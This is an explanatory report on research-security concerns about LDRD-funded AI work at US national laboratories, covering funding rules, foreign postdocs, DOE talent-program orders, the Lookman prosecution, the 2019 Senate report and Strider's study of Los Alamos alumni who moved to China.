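# Research security and foreign-talent concerns about LDRD-funded AI research at the US national laboratories

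## LDRD, the AI work it pays for and the foreign researchers in the laboratories

The United States Department of Energy (DOE) owns 17 national laboratories, which do research on nuclear weapons, energy and basic science. DOE lets each laboratory spend a limited part of its budget on research it chooses, which is called Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD). Some of that money pays for work on artificial intelligence, and many of the laboratories' younger scientists are foreign nationals. DOE has imposed a series of restrictions since 2018, most recently in December 2026, over concern that China recruits these researchers or gains from what they learn. The restrictions are a form of research security, which covers measures to protect publicly funded research from misuse or covert influence by foreign governments.

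The two best-known documents on the subject, a 2019 Senate report and a 2022 report by the company Strider, cover the laboratories in general, not LDRD or AI specifically. Their relevance to LDRD-funded AI research depends on how the projects are funded and who works on them.

### The laboratories and who runs them

Contractors run 16 of the 17 laboratories, and federal staff run the other, the National Energy Technology Laboratory. The National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdocs at Federally Funded Research and Development Centers* (2024) lists seven of the 16 under universities, including Argonne and Lawrence Berkeley; six under nonprofit organizations, including Oak Ridge and Idaho; and three under industry.

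The government hires such an operator under a facility contract. Triad National Security, for example, manages Los Alamos under contract 89233218CNA000001, according to the laboratory's *FY25 Annual Progress Report*. Scientists often cite the contract number in their papers instead of a specific project. Since the contract covers everything the laboratory does, a reader cannot tell from the number alone whether LDRD paid for the work.

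The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), a separately organized agency within DOE, oversees the three industry-run laboratories, Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. Their central task is nuclear weapons. In fiscal year 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025), NNSA work made up 87 percent of the cost base at Los Alamos, 78 percent at Livermore and 63 percent at Sandia, compared with 9 percent at Argonne and 2 percent at Berkeley. These shares are calculated from the cost tables in DOE's *Fiscal Year 2025 Report to Congress* (2026), the latest annual account of LDRD.

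The NNSA laboratories also lean on LDRD much more heavily than the others. The two groups have almost the same cost base, but the NNSA laboratories spend twice as much of it on LDRD:

| Fiscal year 2025 | Cost base | LDRD spending | LDRD as share of cost base | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three NNSA laboratories | $11.93 billion | $669 million | 5.6% | 1,226 |
| Other 14 laboratories | $11.76 billion | $337 million | 2.9% | 1,422 |
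| All 17 | $23.69 billion | $1.01 billion | 4.25% | 2,648 |

Two-thirds of LDRD money goes to the laboratories with the most secret work. The total has nearly doubled in about a decade. It was $527 million for 1,662 projects in fiscal 2014, according to the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development Annual Reports*.

### How LDRD works

Congress authorized LDRD in 1977, when it let laboratories use "a reasonable amount" of their operating budgets for research that employees suggested, according to the Department of Energy's *Legislative History*. DOE gave it the present name in 1991. The ceiling was 8 percent from fiscal 2006 until Congress lowered it to 6 percent in 2014. The U.S. Code's *Funding for laboratory directed research and development* (2025) keeps the limit at 6 percent of the funds that DOE makes available to contractor-run laboratories. For the NNSA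 laboratories, Congress has also set a minimum of 5 percent and a maximum of 7 percent of their national security funds, in the U.S. Code's *Laboratory-directed research and development programs*. No laboratory went above 6 percent in fiscal 2025.

LDRD has no budget line of its own. A laboratory funds it by adding a uniform percentage to the cost of nearly all its other work, including work for other agencies, and pooling the proceeds. At Los Alamos, every $1 million of other work in fiscal 2025 brought in about $55,000 for LDRD. A House committee complained in its report on the fiscal 2004 appropriations bill that this let laboratory directors mix defense and civilian money "at will". DOE responds to this concern with a yearly review, in which each laboratory checks that defense, civilian and homeland security customers get at least their contribution back in relevant projects. But relevance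 is a loose test, so weapons money can support research that is published in an open journal.

The rules for choosing projects are in an order that DOE approved on August 5, 2026, the Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development* (2026), known as Order 413.2D. It formed part of a wider rewrite of DOE's laboratory directives. The process runs roughly as follows:

1. The laboratory writes a program plan that describes its funding areas and its selection process. DOE's local site office approves the plan at least every five years, and again if the selection process changes significantly.
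2. Researchers submit proposals, and the laboratory's own scientists or technical managers review them for innovation and technical quality. DOE wants a significant number of the winners to come from individuals or small teams.
3. The chosen projects run for up to 36 months as a rule. They must be at the forefront of a field relevant to DOE's missions, and they may not top up work that DOE or another customer already funds.
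4. When a project ends, the laboratory sends a report to DOE's Office of Scientific and Technical Information, which keeps a database of results. The laboratory also supplies project data for the annual report to Congress.

Within these limits, practice varies a good deal. Los Alamos spends a quarter of its LDRD money on Exploratory Research, in which staff propose their own ideas and compete for about $350,000 a year. It spends another 22 percent on Director's Initiatives, for which senior leaders pick the topic and invite a proposal. Reviewers still examine the invited proposals, but there is no competition. At Argonne, postdoctoral researchers can apply for small "Seed" projects of their own, according to the *FY 2025 LDRD Summary Report*.

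Under the previous order, from 2018, DOE had to review and concur with every proposed project before work could start. Under the new order, site offices authorize a laboratory's program as a whole, and concurrence on individual projects is no longer necessary. The change takes effect as DOE writes the order into each facility contract. Fermilab's contract has included it since August 18, 2026, according to the list of directives in *FFDG Prime Contract Appendix I Section J9*. The loss for research security is probably modest, because DOE describes the old check as a test of compliance with its policy, not as a vetting of the people involved. However, there is no longer a guarantee that a federal official will see each AI project before it begins.

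Order 413.2D contains no provision on nationality or foreign ties. DOE holds LDRD only to the same requirements as similar research at the laboratory, so limits on foreign researchers in LDRD come from general DOE rules.

### Two AI projects

DOE does not publish the share of LDRD spending that goes to AI. Its report to Congress divides the spending by laboratory, not by field. AI is a priority at some sites, however. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *Strategic Focus Areas* calls AI a continuing focus of the laboratory's research portfolio and credits earlier LDRD support with helping to develop machine learning algorithms and "trustworthy and safe AI systems".

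Los Alamos described two AI projects in its report for fiscal 2025. *Artificial Intelligence for Mission: Test, Evaluation, and Risk* (project 20250639DI) is a project to assess how well AI systems perform across the laboratory's work, and how risky they are where errors would have serious consequences, for example in biosecurity, energy or the simulation of interacting physical processes. The team plans to build a standing pipeline for testing AI systems, assessing their risks and deploying them, using the laboratory's own data, experts and supercomputers. Los Alamos gives no budget for this project alone, but it is one of 19 Director's Initiatives that shared $49 million, an average of about $2.6 million each.

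*Accelerated Discovery of Heat-Resistant Explosives* (20250006DR) applies AI to chemistry. Chemists have traditionally looked for new explosives by modifying known ones, a slow method that often yields nothing better. The researchers use experiments to guide computer models, which they use to build a database of material properties. They train a generative AI system on that database to propose new molecules with the performance and heat stability they want, then synthesize and test the candidates. Projects of this class get about $2 million a year for three years, so the total should be near $6 million.

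### Why the foreign-talent question reaches LDRD

No one has published a count of foreign researchers on LDRD-funded AI projects, so the connection has to be inferred from several pieces of evidence, some stronger than others.

LDRD pays largely for early-stage work. The Department of Energy's *Laboratory Directed Research and Development (LDRD)* describes this work as high-risk research and a "proving ground" for ideas that the department's regular programs often take up later. There are exceptions, such as the 6 percent of its LDRD funds that Los Alamos put into projects that bring more developed technology closer to use.

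Most LDRD work appears to be unclassified, but this is an inference from the publication record, because DOE's report to Congress has no figure for the classified part. Los Alamos attributes 830 of its 2,157 unclassified publications in fiscal 2025, or 38 percent, to LDRD, a program equal to 5.5 percent of its cost base. LDRD evidently produces a lot of open science, but the count excludes classified projects, so it cannot show how many of them there are.

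There is better evidence on postdoctoral researchers ("postdocs"), who hold temporary research posts after a doctorate. The last total for the whole laboratory system is from fiscal 2016, when LDRD supported 1,034 postdocs, or 31 percent of all those in the laboratories, according to FYI, the science policy news service of the American Institute of Physics. In fiscal 2025, LDRD supported 922 postdocs, or 59 percent, at the three NNSA laboratories and the Nevada National Security Sites combined, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *LDRD Performance Metrics*. Los Alamos defines "supported" generously, counting anyone who charges at least 10 percent of their time to LDRD. Even so, postdocs worked 39 percent of all LDRD hours at Los Alamos, and students another 18 percent.

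In October 2023, 55 percent of postdocs at federally funded research centers (2,010 of 3,629) were on temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. Of all the postdocs counted, 3,383 worked at DOE laboratories. The share on temporary visas was 64 percent at university-run centers and 42 percent at industry-run centers, which are almost all NNSA laboratories. In computer and information sciences, the category closest to AI, 96 of 188 postdocs were on temporary visas. These figures understate the number of non-citizens because the count groups green-card holders with citizens.

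If LDRD-supported postdocs at the NNSA laboratories resemble the other postdocs there, roughly 380 of the 922 hold temporary visas. This is a rough guess from figures for different years. It cannot be narrowed to AI, and it cannot be narrowed to China because the census has no breakdown by country.

Los Alamos used LDRD money for postdocs to fund a machine learning project on the behavior of molecules, and the results appeared in a chemistry journal in April 2025. Laboratory researchers also share knowledge with people who never join the staff. Los Alamos LDRD researchers reported 1,952 outside collaborations over fiscal 2024 and 2025, and 395 of these, about a fifth, were with foreign partners.

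### Classified, export-controlled and open research

The legal status of the work determines what a foreign researcher may lawfully learn. Classified research is open only to people with a security clearance, which foreign nationals generally cannot get. Export-controlled research is unclassified, but the law restricts sharing certain technical information with foreigners, in some cases even inside the United States. Export controls mostly affect later-stage development with commercial or military value.

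Fundamental research is basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. President Reagan set the policy for it in a 1985 directive, NSDD-189, which the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Research Security Policies* (2025) describes as still the basic framework. Under the directive, the government should leave the results unrestricted unless national security requires control, in which case it should classify the work.

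LDRD projects can fall under any of these headings. DOE's order allows for classified projects, since it adjusts the final reporting requirement to a project's classification. The explosives project probably involves some controlled information. The work on molecules was open enough to be featured on a journal cover.

A foreign postdoc who learns the results of fundamental research breaks no secrecy rule. Another government could gain mainly a trained person, along with unpublished know-how and perhaps a head start. This is why research security policy, as the Congressional Research Service points out, deals mostly with researchers' relationships and behavior, while classification and export controls deal with information.

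### Talent recruitment programs and three kinds of rule

A talent recruitment program is a foreign government's offer of money, posts or laboratories to researchers in return for work or knowledge. The best known is China's Thousand Talents Program, which began in 2008 and added a youth branch in 2011. Membership is not in itself espionage, and US law is strictest about a narrower class of "malign" programs. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 requires researchers on federal awards to disclose any talent program contract and certify every year that they belong to no malign program, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Research Security Policies* (2026). Congress wrote these provisions with applications for federal awards in mind, but LDRD proposals go to the laboratory's own reviewers, and DOE has separate rules for laboratory staff.

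Those rules are of three kinds:

- An **affiliation rule** turns on a person's foreign ties, such as a contract with a talent recruitment program.
- A **subject rule** turns on the research area. DOE's main example is its Science and Technology Risk Matrix, a list of unclassified fields in which it limits work with "countries of risk": China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and, later, Belarus.
- A **nationality rule** turns on citizenship, whatever the person has or has not done.

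A single laboratory can apply affiliation, nationality and subject rules, with quite different results for different people. An American citizen who signs a Thousand Talents contract breaks an affiliation rule, but a nationality rule does not apply to him. A nationality rule does apply to a Chinese postdoc, even if she has no link to any talent program, and under a subject rule her place on an LDRD project would depend on which parts of AI DOE has listed.

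## The first DOE restrictions, the Lookman case and the Senate report, 2018 to 2020

DOE tightened its vetting in December 2018 and issued Order 486.1, which banned laboratory staff from talent recruitment programs, on June 7, 2019. The Senate report on these programs came five months later, and a stricter order, 486.1A, followed in September 2020. During the same period, federal prosecutors prosecuted Turab Lookman, a Los Alamos physicist, for lying about his dealings with the Thousand Talents Program. Lookman had also done machine learning research with LDRD money.

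### Turab Lookman

Lookman moved from India to Britain at 13, earned a doctorate in theoretical physics in London and taught in Canada for about 20 years before joining Los Alamos. He became a US citizen in 2008, and the laboratory later made him a Laboratory Fellow, one of its highest honors. These details come from APA Justice, an advocacy group for Asian American scientists, which took them from local newspapers.

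On June 6, 2018, a counterintelligence investigator at the laboratory asked Lookman whether the Thousand Talents Program had recruited him or he had applied for a job with it. He said no, but later admitted in a plea agreement that he had applied and that the program had accepted him and offered him money (Department of Justice, *Former scientist from Los Alamos National Laboratory pleads guilty in federal court*, 2020).

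A grand jury indicted Lookman on May 22, 2019, on three counts of making false statements, and Los Alamos fired him after his arrest. He pleaded not guilty, then pleaded guilty to one count in January 2020. He faced up to five years in prison and a $250,000 fine. On September 11, 2020, the court gave him five years of probation and a $75,000 fine, and barred him from leaving New Mexico during the probation, according to the Department of Justice's *Former Employee At Los Alamos National Laboratory Sentenced To Probation* (2020).

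Prosecutors called Lookman a serious threat to national security, citing his high-level clearance, several bank accounts and possible citizenship in several countries. His lawyer replied that they had overstated his access to highly classified information. Prosecutors did not charge him with espionage, theft of trade secrets or mishandling classified information. According to press accounts collected by APA Justice, there was no evidence that he had unlawfully obtained nuclear weapons secrets or planned to share them.

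The connection to LDRD is in his own slides. Lookman, in *Accelerated Materials Discovery*, a talk from 2018, put an LDRD project number, 20140013DR, on his diagram of "adaptive learning", a method for finding new materials with few experiments. One of his examples was an alloy search that he and his colleagues had published in *Nature Communications* in 2016. They wanted a nickel-titanium alloy with low thermal hysteresis, which is the gap between the temperatures at which an alloy changes its structure on heating and on cooling. There were about 800,000 possible recipes, and the team had measurements for only 22. The search went in a loop:

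1. The researchers trained a model on the measured alloys. For each untested recipe, it gave a predicted hysteresis and an estimate of how uncertain that prediction was.
2. They chose the next recipes by "expected improvement", a score that favors alloys with a good prediction but also gives credit for uncertainty, so that the search does not get stuck near the alloys it started from.
3. They made and measured the chosen alloys, added the results to the data and trained the model again.

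After nine rounds the team had made 36 new alloys, and 14 of them beat the earlier mark of 3.15 kelvin. The best reached 1.84 kelvin, an improvement of 42 percent.

So the case does connect one person to LDRD, AI and a talent program. The last slides present a newer project with a number in the same series, 20190001DR, that would use machine learning in the search for degradable plastics. Lookman seems to have been helping to plan more LDRD-funded AI work in the same year he gave the false answer.

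None of the charges concerned these projects, however, and Lookman had published the method. His slides name collaborators at Xi'an Jiaotong University and in Harbin. Some of his contact with China came through the laboratory's own joint research with that country, which DOE later ended. Since Chinese researchers already had access to the method, a Thousand Talents post would mainly have given China his time and experience.

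Only an affiliation rule fits the case of Lookman, an American citizen, and in June 2018 DOE had no order against talent programs.

### The December 2018 memorandum and the Risk Matrix

In December 2018 DOE's deputy secretary signed a memorandum on international engagement in science and technology. It called for the Risk Matrix, DOE's subject-based rule, to protect emerging research that neither classification nor export control covers, mainly for the sake of economic competitiveness.

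DOE was still developing the matrix in November 2019. AI was one of its six areas by December 2022 at the latest, in the Department of Energy's *Introduction to the Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2022). The others are quantum information, high performance computing, batteries, bioscience and particle accelerators. DOE sorts the topics in each area by color:

| Color | Meaning | Consequence for nationals of countries of risk | AI examples from 2022 |
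|---|---|---|---|
| Green | No particular economic sensitivity | No extra controls | Basic research on machine learning methods; combining simulations with machine learning |
| Yellow | Could become red, or calls for more vigilance | The laboratory monitors the topic and decides on controls | Corrupting a model's training data; detecting inputs designed to fool a classifier |
| Red | Sharing could significantly harm critical US interests | Extra vetting, with approval from both the field office and headquarters | Missing from the published tables |

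The published tables have only green and yellow columns, so outsiders cannot tell which AI topics are red. The 2022 edition does give a rule of thumb that machine learning research is restricted if it uses restricted training data.

DOE made AI the priority of its 2025 revision of the risk matrix. The current edition, *The Science & Technology (S&T) Risk Matrix* (2026), assigns AI work a color based largely on the field in which researchers apply it. A generative model gets the color of the data it imitates, and an AI agent is yellow if its task is to explore a yellow field. General work on algorithms stays green if scientists ordinarily publish that kind of research and it poses no foreseeable harm to American commercial development.

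Most LDRD-funded AI research is therefore probably green or yellow. DOE does not normally expect early research or first prototypes to be red, and it judges a project by the level the technology has reached, whatever the researchers hope to achieve. The current Los Alamos project on testing AI systems may well have yellow parts. In biology, DOE lists benchmarks of an AI system's scientific ability as green and benchmarks of its risks as yellow. A Chinese postdoc could still work on a yellow topic if the laboratory allowed it.

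### Order 486.1

DOE issued Order 486.1 sixteen days after Lookman's indictment, but the policy came from an earlier memorandum by the energy secretary, dated January 31, 2019. The order prohibits people from taking part in a talent recruitment program of a country of risk while they work for DOE or under a covered contract.

In the order, the Department of Energy (2019) treated compensation for knowledge as a mark of a talent program, whether that was cash, research funding, an honorary title or the promise of a later reward. An invitation to speak at a conference would not necessarily count. DOE was most concerned about programs that let people keep their American research jobs while a foreign state paid them. Its counterintelligence office keeps a list of the programs the order covers.

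The ban applies to federal staff and the contractor's employees, including postdocs on a laboratory's payroll, and to joint appointees and research subcontractors who work on site. It does not cover a university scientist who contributes to an LDRD project under a subcontract but does all the work on campus. The 2019 order also did not cover several other groups, including university researchers on DOE grants, visitors using DOE's shared research facilities and outside partners in cooperative research agreements.

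Federal employees had to tell their supervisor and an ethics official before they discussed joining a program, and those already in one had 30 days to report it. Laboratories run by contractors had to use "due diligence" to find participants, report to DOE every quarter, and notify the counterintelligence office within five business days of learning about a case. Once DOE confirmed that someone was in a covered program, the laboratory had 30 days to make sure that the person was no longer both participating in the program and working under the contract. The order created no new crime, and its penalties were employment and contract measures, up to dismissal for federal staff.

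In practice the system depended on people reporting themselves. Berkeley Lab's notice to staff, *Foreign Government Talent Recruitment Programs*, calls self-identification the "key requirement".

By an early count, fewer than 12 people had come forward. This could mean that few laboratory researchers belonged to these programs or that few members admitted it, so the count doesn't show how common membership was. Members had reason to keep quiet, because disclosure meant giving up either the program or the laboratory work, and many Thousand Talents contracts forbade them to reveal that they had joined. Some may also have quietly left a program before the reporting began, and the order covered only current participation.

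### The Senate report

On November 18, 2019, after an eight-month inquiry, the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations released a staff report on China's talent recruitment programs, and it held a hearing the next day. The subcommittee's record of both is *Securing the U.S. Research Enterprise from China's Talent Recruitment Plans* (2021).

According to the report's chapter on DOE, the laboratories had more than 35,000 foreign researchers in 2018, about 10,000 of them from China. The total is about ten times the number of postdocs, so it probably includes many short-term visitors and facility users. The chapter also reports that nine former laboratory employees with links to talent programs had held security clearances. Because of those clearances, most of the nine were presumably American citizens, like Lookman, so it would be a mistake to compare them with the 10,000 Chinese researchers.

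The chapter describes in detail the cases of three anonymous people, Individuals M, N and O. In the best-known episode, someone removed more than 30,000 unclassified files from a laboratory without permission shortly before returning to China. Senator Rob Portman, the subcommittee's chairman, also told the hearing about a Thousand Talents member who took intellectual property created at a laboratory and filed for a US patent on it in the name of a Chinese company.

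These cases are more serious than Lookman's because something of value left the laboratory. But DOE counterintelligence staff wrote the anonymous accounts, and readers cannot check them against court records, as they can in Lookman's case. "Unclassified" can also cover anything from published papers to export-controlled data. The accounts are good evidence that talent programs reached people inside the laboratories, but poor evidence of how often this happened, because DOE supplied them as examples of successful recruitment.

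The chapter does not single out LDRD or AI. Portman cited AI and 5G wireless technology as examples of knowledge that China had acquired through talent programs, but he was talking about American research in general.

Chris Fall, the director of DOE's Office of Science, testified that talent programs had offered hundreds of thousands or even millions of dollars to individuals while US agencies were supporting them, and that some former laboratory staff were now affiliated with foreign military research programs. When asked, he said he knew of DOE-funded researchers who had failed to disclose that they belonged to a Chinese program. His answer gives some support to the view that the low number of self-reports reflected concealment, although "DOE-funded" also includes university researchers, who were not subject to the order.

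Senator Tom Carper asked each witness at the hearing how much the United States had lost to China, or at least how to measure the loss, but nobody could give a total. Fall suggested looking at the growth in Chinese patents, but noted that only some of them drew on appropriated research. Rebecca Keiser of the National Science Foundation, which funds basic research and requires open results, described the narrower risk of someone taking a project to China before the American team has published. That risk also applies to open LDRD work.

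### Objections and DOE's reply

Many of the objections at the time came from universities. Carper told the hearing that at least one university president had publicly described the FBI's outreach as an inappropriate request to spy on foreign-born students. Several universities had written open letters to assure their communities that they still welcomed people from around the world. John Brown, the head of the FBI's counterintelligence division, denied that the bureau intended to spy on students and said that ethnicity played no role in its investigations. He also acknowledged that taking part in a talent program is not by itself illegal.

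Some people, including government officials, also worried about morale. Michael Lauer of the National Institutes of Health warned about the effect on honest foreign-born researchers. He believed that violators were a small proportion of scientists. Foreign-born researchers had won 38 percent of American Nobel Prizes in physics, chemistry and medicine since 2000.

The Justice Department's China Initiative, which ran from November 2018 to February 2022, drew the sharpest criticism. Its stated targets were economic espionage and trade-secret theft, but it also covered researchers accused of hiding ties to China. Critics argued that it treated failures to disclose as spying and cast suspicion on scientists of Chinese descent.

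The department listed Lookman's case as part of the initiative, and the case partly supports the first complaint. Prosecutors described a grave danger to the country but obtained a conviction for one false statement. However, he had lied directly to an investigator while holding a clearance at a nuclear weapons laboratory, which is worse than leaving a line blank on a form. The second complaint applies less to him because his family came from India.

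Fall replied for DOE that the department was moving carefully to avoid harming American science. He cited the Large Hadron Collider in Europe and a neutrino project at Fermilab as collaborations that depend on exchanging people and money across borders, and said DOE planned to expand work with countries that share its scientific principles. He also stressed that the new policy covered only talent programs from four countries and did not extend to university grantees.

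This is a fair defense of Order 486.1, which applied to people based on what they had agreed to do for a foreign government. It is a weaker defense of the Risk Matrix, because a Chinese national working on a red topic needs special approval even without any link to the Chinese state.

### Order 486.1A

DOE replaced the first order on September 4, 2020, a week before Lookman's sentencing. The new order, *Foreign Government Sponsored or Affiliated Activities* (2020), divides foreign ties into two classes.

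Talent recruitment programs of countries of risk remain banned, with no exemptions. The definition has widened to cover any effort that a foreign government organizes, manages or funds, even indirectly, to recruit scientists or students. Payment in exchange for knowledge is no longer a defining feature.

The other class is new and covers most other professional ties to a country of risk:

- a job;
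- research funding, or support in kind such as laboratory space, equipment or staff;
- participation in a government grant program, or an application to one;
- an academic or professional appointment, even if it is honorary and unpaid.

The rule covers ties to companies and institutions as well as governments. It applies to any organization formed under the law of a country of risk, or owned, controlled or influenced by that country's nationals, so it covers a visiting professorship at a Chinese university. Ordinary scientific collaboration has some protection, since in-kind help does not count if its only purpose is a jointly written, public paper on fundamental research. DOE also exempted its own international projects under government agreements.

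Federal and contractor employees need an exemption to keep a tie in this second class. For a laboratory scientist, the laboratory first decides whether to request one. The request then passes through the local DOE office, the program offices, an under secretary and the deputy secretary before the energy secretary or a delegate decides. In the meantime, the scientist must suspend either the outside activity or the laboratory work within 30 days. Few researchers would go through all this for an honorary title, so the requirement probably works as a ban in many cases.

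The new order also widened the ban on talent programs to cover anyone who does research on site under the laboratory's contract, paid or unpaid, and on-site partners in cooperative research agreements. Users of DOE's shared facilities remained exempt. In December 2020, Berkeley Lab's *Affiliate Disclosure of Foreign Government Sponsored Affiliated Activities* (2020) also required affiliates, who hold appointments at the laboratory without being employees, to disclose talent program membership. They had to file a disclosure before the laboratory would extend their appointments.

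Laboratories still report to DOE every quarter, but they must now give details of each case, including the country, the type of activity, its value, its duration and the technical area. They do not have to report how the person's laboratory work was funded. DOE should therefore be able to identify the AI cases from its own files, but it would have to ask the laboratories which of those involved LDRD.

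## The Strider report on Los Alamos alumni and the response, 2021 to 2024

On September 22, 2022, the private intelligence company Strider Technologies published *The Los Alamos Club*, a study of scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and then moved to China. Since 2019, DOE's Orders 486.1 and 486.1A had banned laboratory staff from Chinese talent programs. The study is mostly about people who left before those orders, and none of its cases is about AI. Within two weeks, however, members of Congress were citing it as proof that the laboratories had a serious problem.

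### How Strider made its count

The idea for the Strider report came from a 2017 article in the *South China Morning Post*, which reported that so many former Los Alamos scientists were working in China that people called them the "Los Alamos Club". The newspaper had no count, so Strider set out to count them.

Greg Levesque, Strider's chief executive, told Federal News Network that the company collects public information overseas, processes most of it automatically and analyzes Chinese texts in the original language. He said its analysts then narrow the results to individuals. The report's footnotes cite sources such as Chinese university staff pages, laboratory news and tender notices, along with English-language records from Los Alamos and the University of Nevada. Strider did not publish the full list of names or its rules for including someone, so outsiders can check the cases it describes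 but not the total.

Strider sells this kind of intelligence to customers that include companies, universities and governments that want to screen people for ties to foreign states. It announced a five-year Pentagon contract in October 2026. The company also uses the Los Alamos findings in its marketing. Strider's *Los Alamos to the PRC* advertises the discovery of a "hidden network" and "covert recruitment", although the company worked from public sources. Strider's commercial interest is a reason to look closely at how it interprets the findings, though it does not make them wrong.

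Strider found at least 162 scientists who had worked at Los Alamos and returned to China between 1987 and 2021:

| Position at Los Alamos | Returned | In Thousand Talents or its youth branch | In another talent program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent staff | 15 | 13 | 0 |
| Postdocs | 98 | 46 | 31 |
| Visiting scholars | 49 | 0 | No figure |
| Total | 162 | 59 | At least 31 |

The split between staff and postdocs in the last two columns is calculated from Strider's totals. Of the 59 people in the Thousand Talents Program, 17 joined the main program and 42 joined the youth branch, which is for scientists under 40. Of the 113 former staff and postdocs, 90, or 80 percent, were in a talent program. Members of the main program received about $155,000 personally and a research subsidy of $465,000 to $775,000. Youth members received about half as much personally and a subsidy of $155,000 to $465,000.

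Strider says it is not suggesting that anyone named in the report broke the law. It also does not argue that Los Alamos was complicit.

### Zhao Yusheng, He Duanwei and Chen Shiyi

The report's most detailed account of possible technology transfer concerns a senior scientist and his postdoc. The scientist, Zhao Yusheng, worked at Los Alamos for about 18 years and led its team on high-pressure materials. He held a Q clearance, which gives access to top-secret nuclear weapons information. He received at least 28 government grants worth $19.8 million, some of them for sensitive research. In 2004 and 2005 he led a joint DOE and Defense Department project on superhard noses for warheads that penetrate deep into the ground.

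Zhao sponsored at least 25 postdocs, at least eight of whom came from China and later returned. One was He Duanwei, who worked at Los Alamos from 2000 to 2003, possibly until 2005, and returned to China in 2006. In 2004 Zhao wrote in a Los Alamos journal that superhard composites were highly promising for penetrating targets at hypersonic speed. Three years later, He Duanwei filed a Chinese national defense patent for an "ultra-thick penetrating warhead". After China approved it in 2011, he co-led part of a defense project on making superhard diamond. A scientist from the Chinese Academy of Engineering Physics (CAEP), which develops China's nuclear weapons, also took part. By 2022, He Duanwei headed a laboratory at Sichuan University that CAEP helped run.

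Strider concludes that He Duanwei "likely leveraged or replicated" research from Los Alamos. That is plausible, but the evidence is the order of events and the similarity of the subjects. Strider cites his university web page for the patent and does not compare the patent's contents with the American work. If he left in 2003, Zhao's warhead project had not yet begun. Zhao's article was also public, so the general idea was available to anyone. Still, a young scientist would probably have learned a good deal in three years in Zhao's group about making and testing such materials that he could not have learned from an article.

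The Thousand Talents Program had little to do with any transfer. He Duanwei went home two years before the program existed, and Zhao joined it in 2016, after he had left Los Alamos for the University of Nevada, Las Vegas. (Strider gives both 2010 and 2012 for Zhao's departure, but 2010 is more likely because the university's regents considered his appointment that June.) An affiliation rule like DOE's ban on talent programs would therefore not have stopped He Duanwei from working with Zhao, at least on the known facts, but a nationality rule would have.

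Zhao's new employer in China was Southern University of Science and Technology (SUSTech) in Shenzhen, whose president, Chen Shiyi, was also a former Los Alamos scientist. Chen, an expert on turbulence, spent the 1990s at Los Alamos, moved to Johns Hopkins University in 2001 and started Peking University's engineering college in 2005. He later directed a state laboratory at Peking University that, according to Strider, played a key role in developing China's hypersonic glide vehicle. He led SUSTech from 2015 to 2020 and was good at recruiting people with links to Los Alamos. At least 15 Los Alamos alumni worked at SUSTech in 2022.

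### What the numbers can support

Strider counted only the 162 researchers who returned to China. No count exists of all the Chinese researchers who passed through Los Alamos in those 35 years, so the share who returned is unknown. It would be about a third if there were 500 researchers in total and 8 percent if there were 2,000. The 162 returns average fewer than five a year.

The 80 percent figure for talent programs is probably too high for returnees in general, because universities advertise their prize recruits, while a scientist who took an ordinary job is harder to find in public sources. Talent programs are also a very broad category. China has more than 470 of them, according to Strider, and some belong to a single city or institution.

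Membership in a talent program may also have come with the job a scientist returned to, rather than being the reason for the return. More than 40 percent of SUSTech's faculty were in the Thousand Talents Program or its youth branch, according to a Chinese education ministry outlet that Strider cites, so membership looks like a common part of a job offer there. Some of these scientists would presumably have returned anyway and taken whatever funding was available.

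Strider's chart of recruits by year cannot show whether the total number of returnees rose, because it includes only members of a program that started in 2008. Recruitment peaked between 2013 and 2016, soon after the program's youth branch began. Strider writes that upwards of ten scientists returned as program members in each of those years, but its chart has only two years with ten recruits and none with more. The later decline is also uncertain, because information about the program began to disappear from Chinese public sources in October 2018.

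The Chinese government clearly influenced some of the returns. Wang Hsing-lin left Los Alamos in 2016, after 21 years, and went to SUSTech through the Thousand Talents Program. At least ten postdocs and visiting scholars had come to Los Alamos on Chinese government scholarships that required them to return to China. They had made this commitment before they arrived, so a ban on joining talent programs while at the laboratory would have come too late to change it.

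### A study with a comparison group

Shi, Liu and Wang (2023), in *Has China's Young Thousand Talents program been successful*, compared scientists who accepted an offer from the youth branch with scientists who refused one. They studied its first four cohorts, from 2011 to 2013. The following figures, which describe the two groups before any move to China, are from SCCEI's *Evaluating the Success of China’s “Young Thousand Talents” STEM Recruitment Program*, a summary by a Stanford research center on China's economy:

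| | Accepted (399 people) | Declined (73 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Publications per year | 2.39 | 2.93 |
| Held a faculty post overseas | 14% | 89% |
| Research grants per year (2010 dollars) | $4,439 | $30,365 |

The returnees were good scientists, but few had a faculty post or much research funding of their own. The researchers matched them with scientists of similar education and early performance who had stayed in academia abroad. After the move, the returnees published 27 percent more papers than the matched scientists and 2.4 times as many as last author, the position that usually goes to the head of the research group. When the researchers adjusted for funding and team size, the last-author ratio fell to 1.4. Much of the program's effect therefore seems to come from giving young scientists the means to run their own group.

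This fits the Los Alamos figures fairly well, since 42 of the 59 Thousand Talents members Strider found were in the youth branch. It also suggests that a postdoc on an LDRD project, with a temporary post and no independent budget, is a more likely recruit than an established staff scientist. Offering such a person a secure job in the United States might be as effective at keeping them as a rule against talent programs. But the study covers scientists in general, not national laboratory scientists in particular. It also can't show how many of the 399 would have returned without the program, because everyone in both groups had received an offer.

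### Strider's best reply, and the case of AI

Strider can reply that its argument doesn't depend on a return rate or on anyone committing a crime. A scientist can lawfully learn something at Los Alamos and lawfully use it in China, and the Chinese military may benefit just as much as if he had stolen it. A few exceptional scientists can also matter more than a hundred ordinary ones. Chen's career supports this, because he built up institutions and recruited others as well as doing research.

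The Strider report gives good reason to think that obeying the law does not remove the risk. It is less useful for estimating the damage, because Strider cannot separate what Chen learned at Los Alamos from his own talent or his years at Johns Hopkins. Strider also documented fewer military links than the headline number suggests. Apart from the alumni at SUSTech, it found at least 13 who had worked for defense organizations or on research they sponsored, and at least seven with ties to CAEP. The two groups may overlap. The Washington Times (2022) nevertheless reported that more than 160 researchers had returned to help weapons programs.

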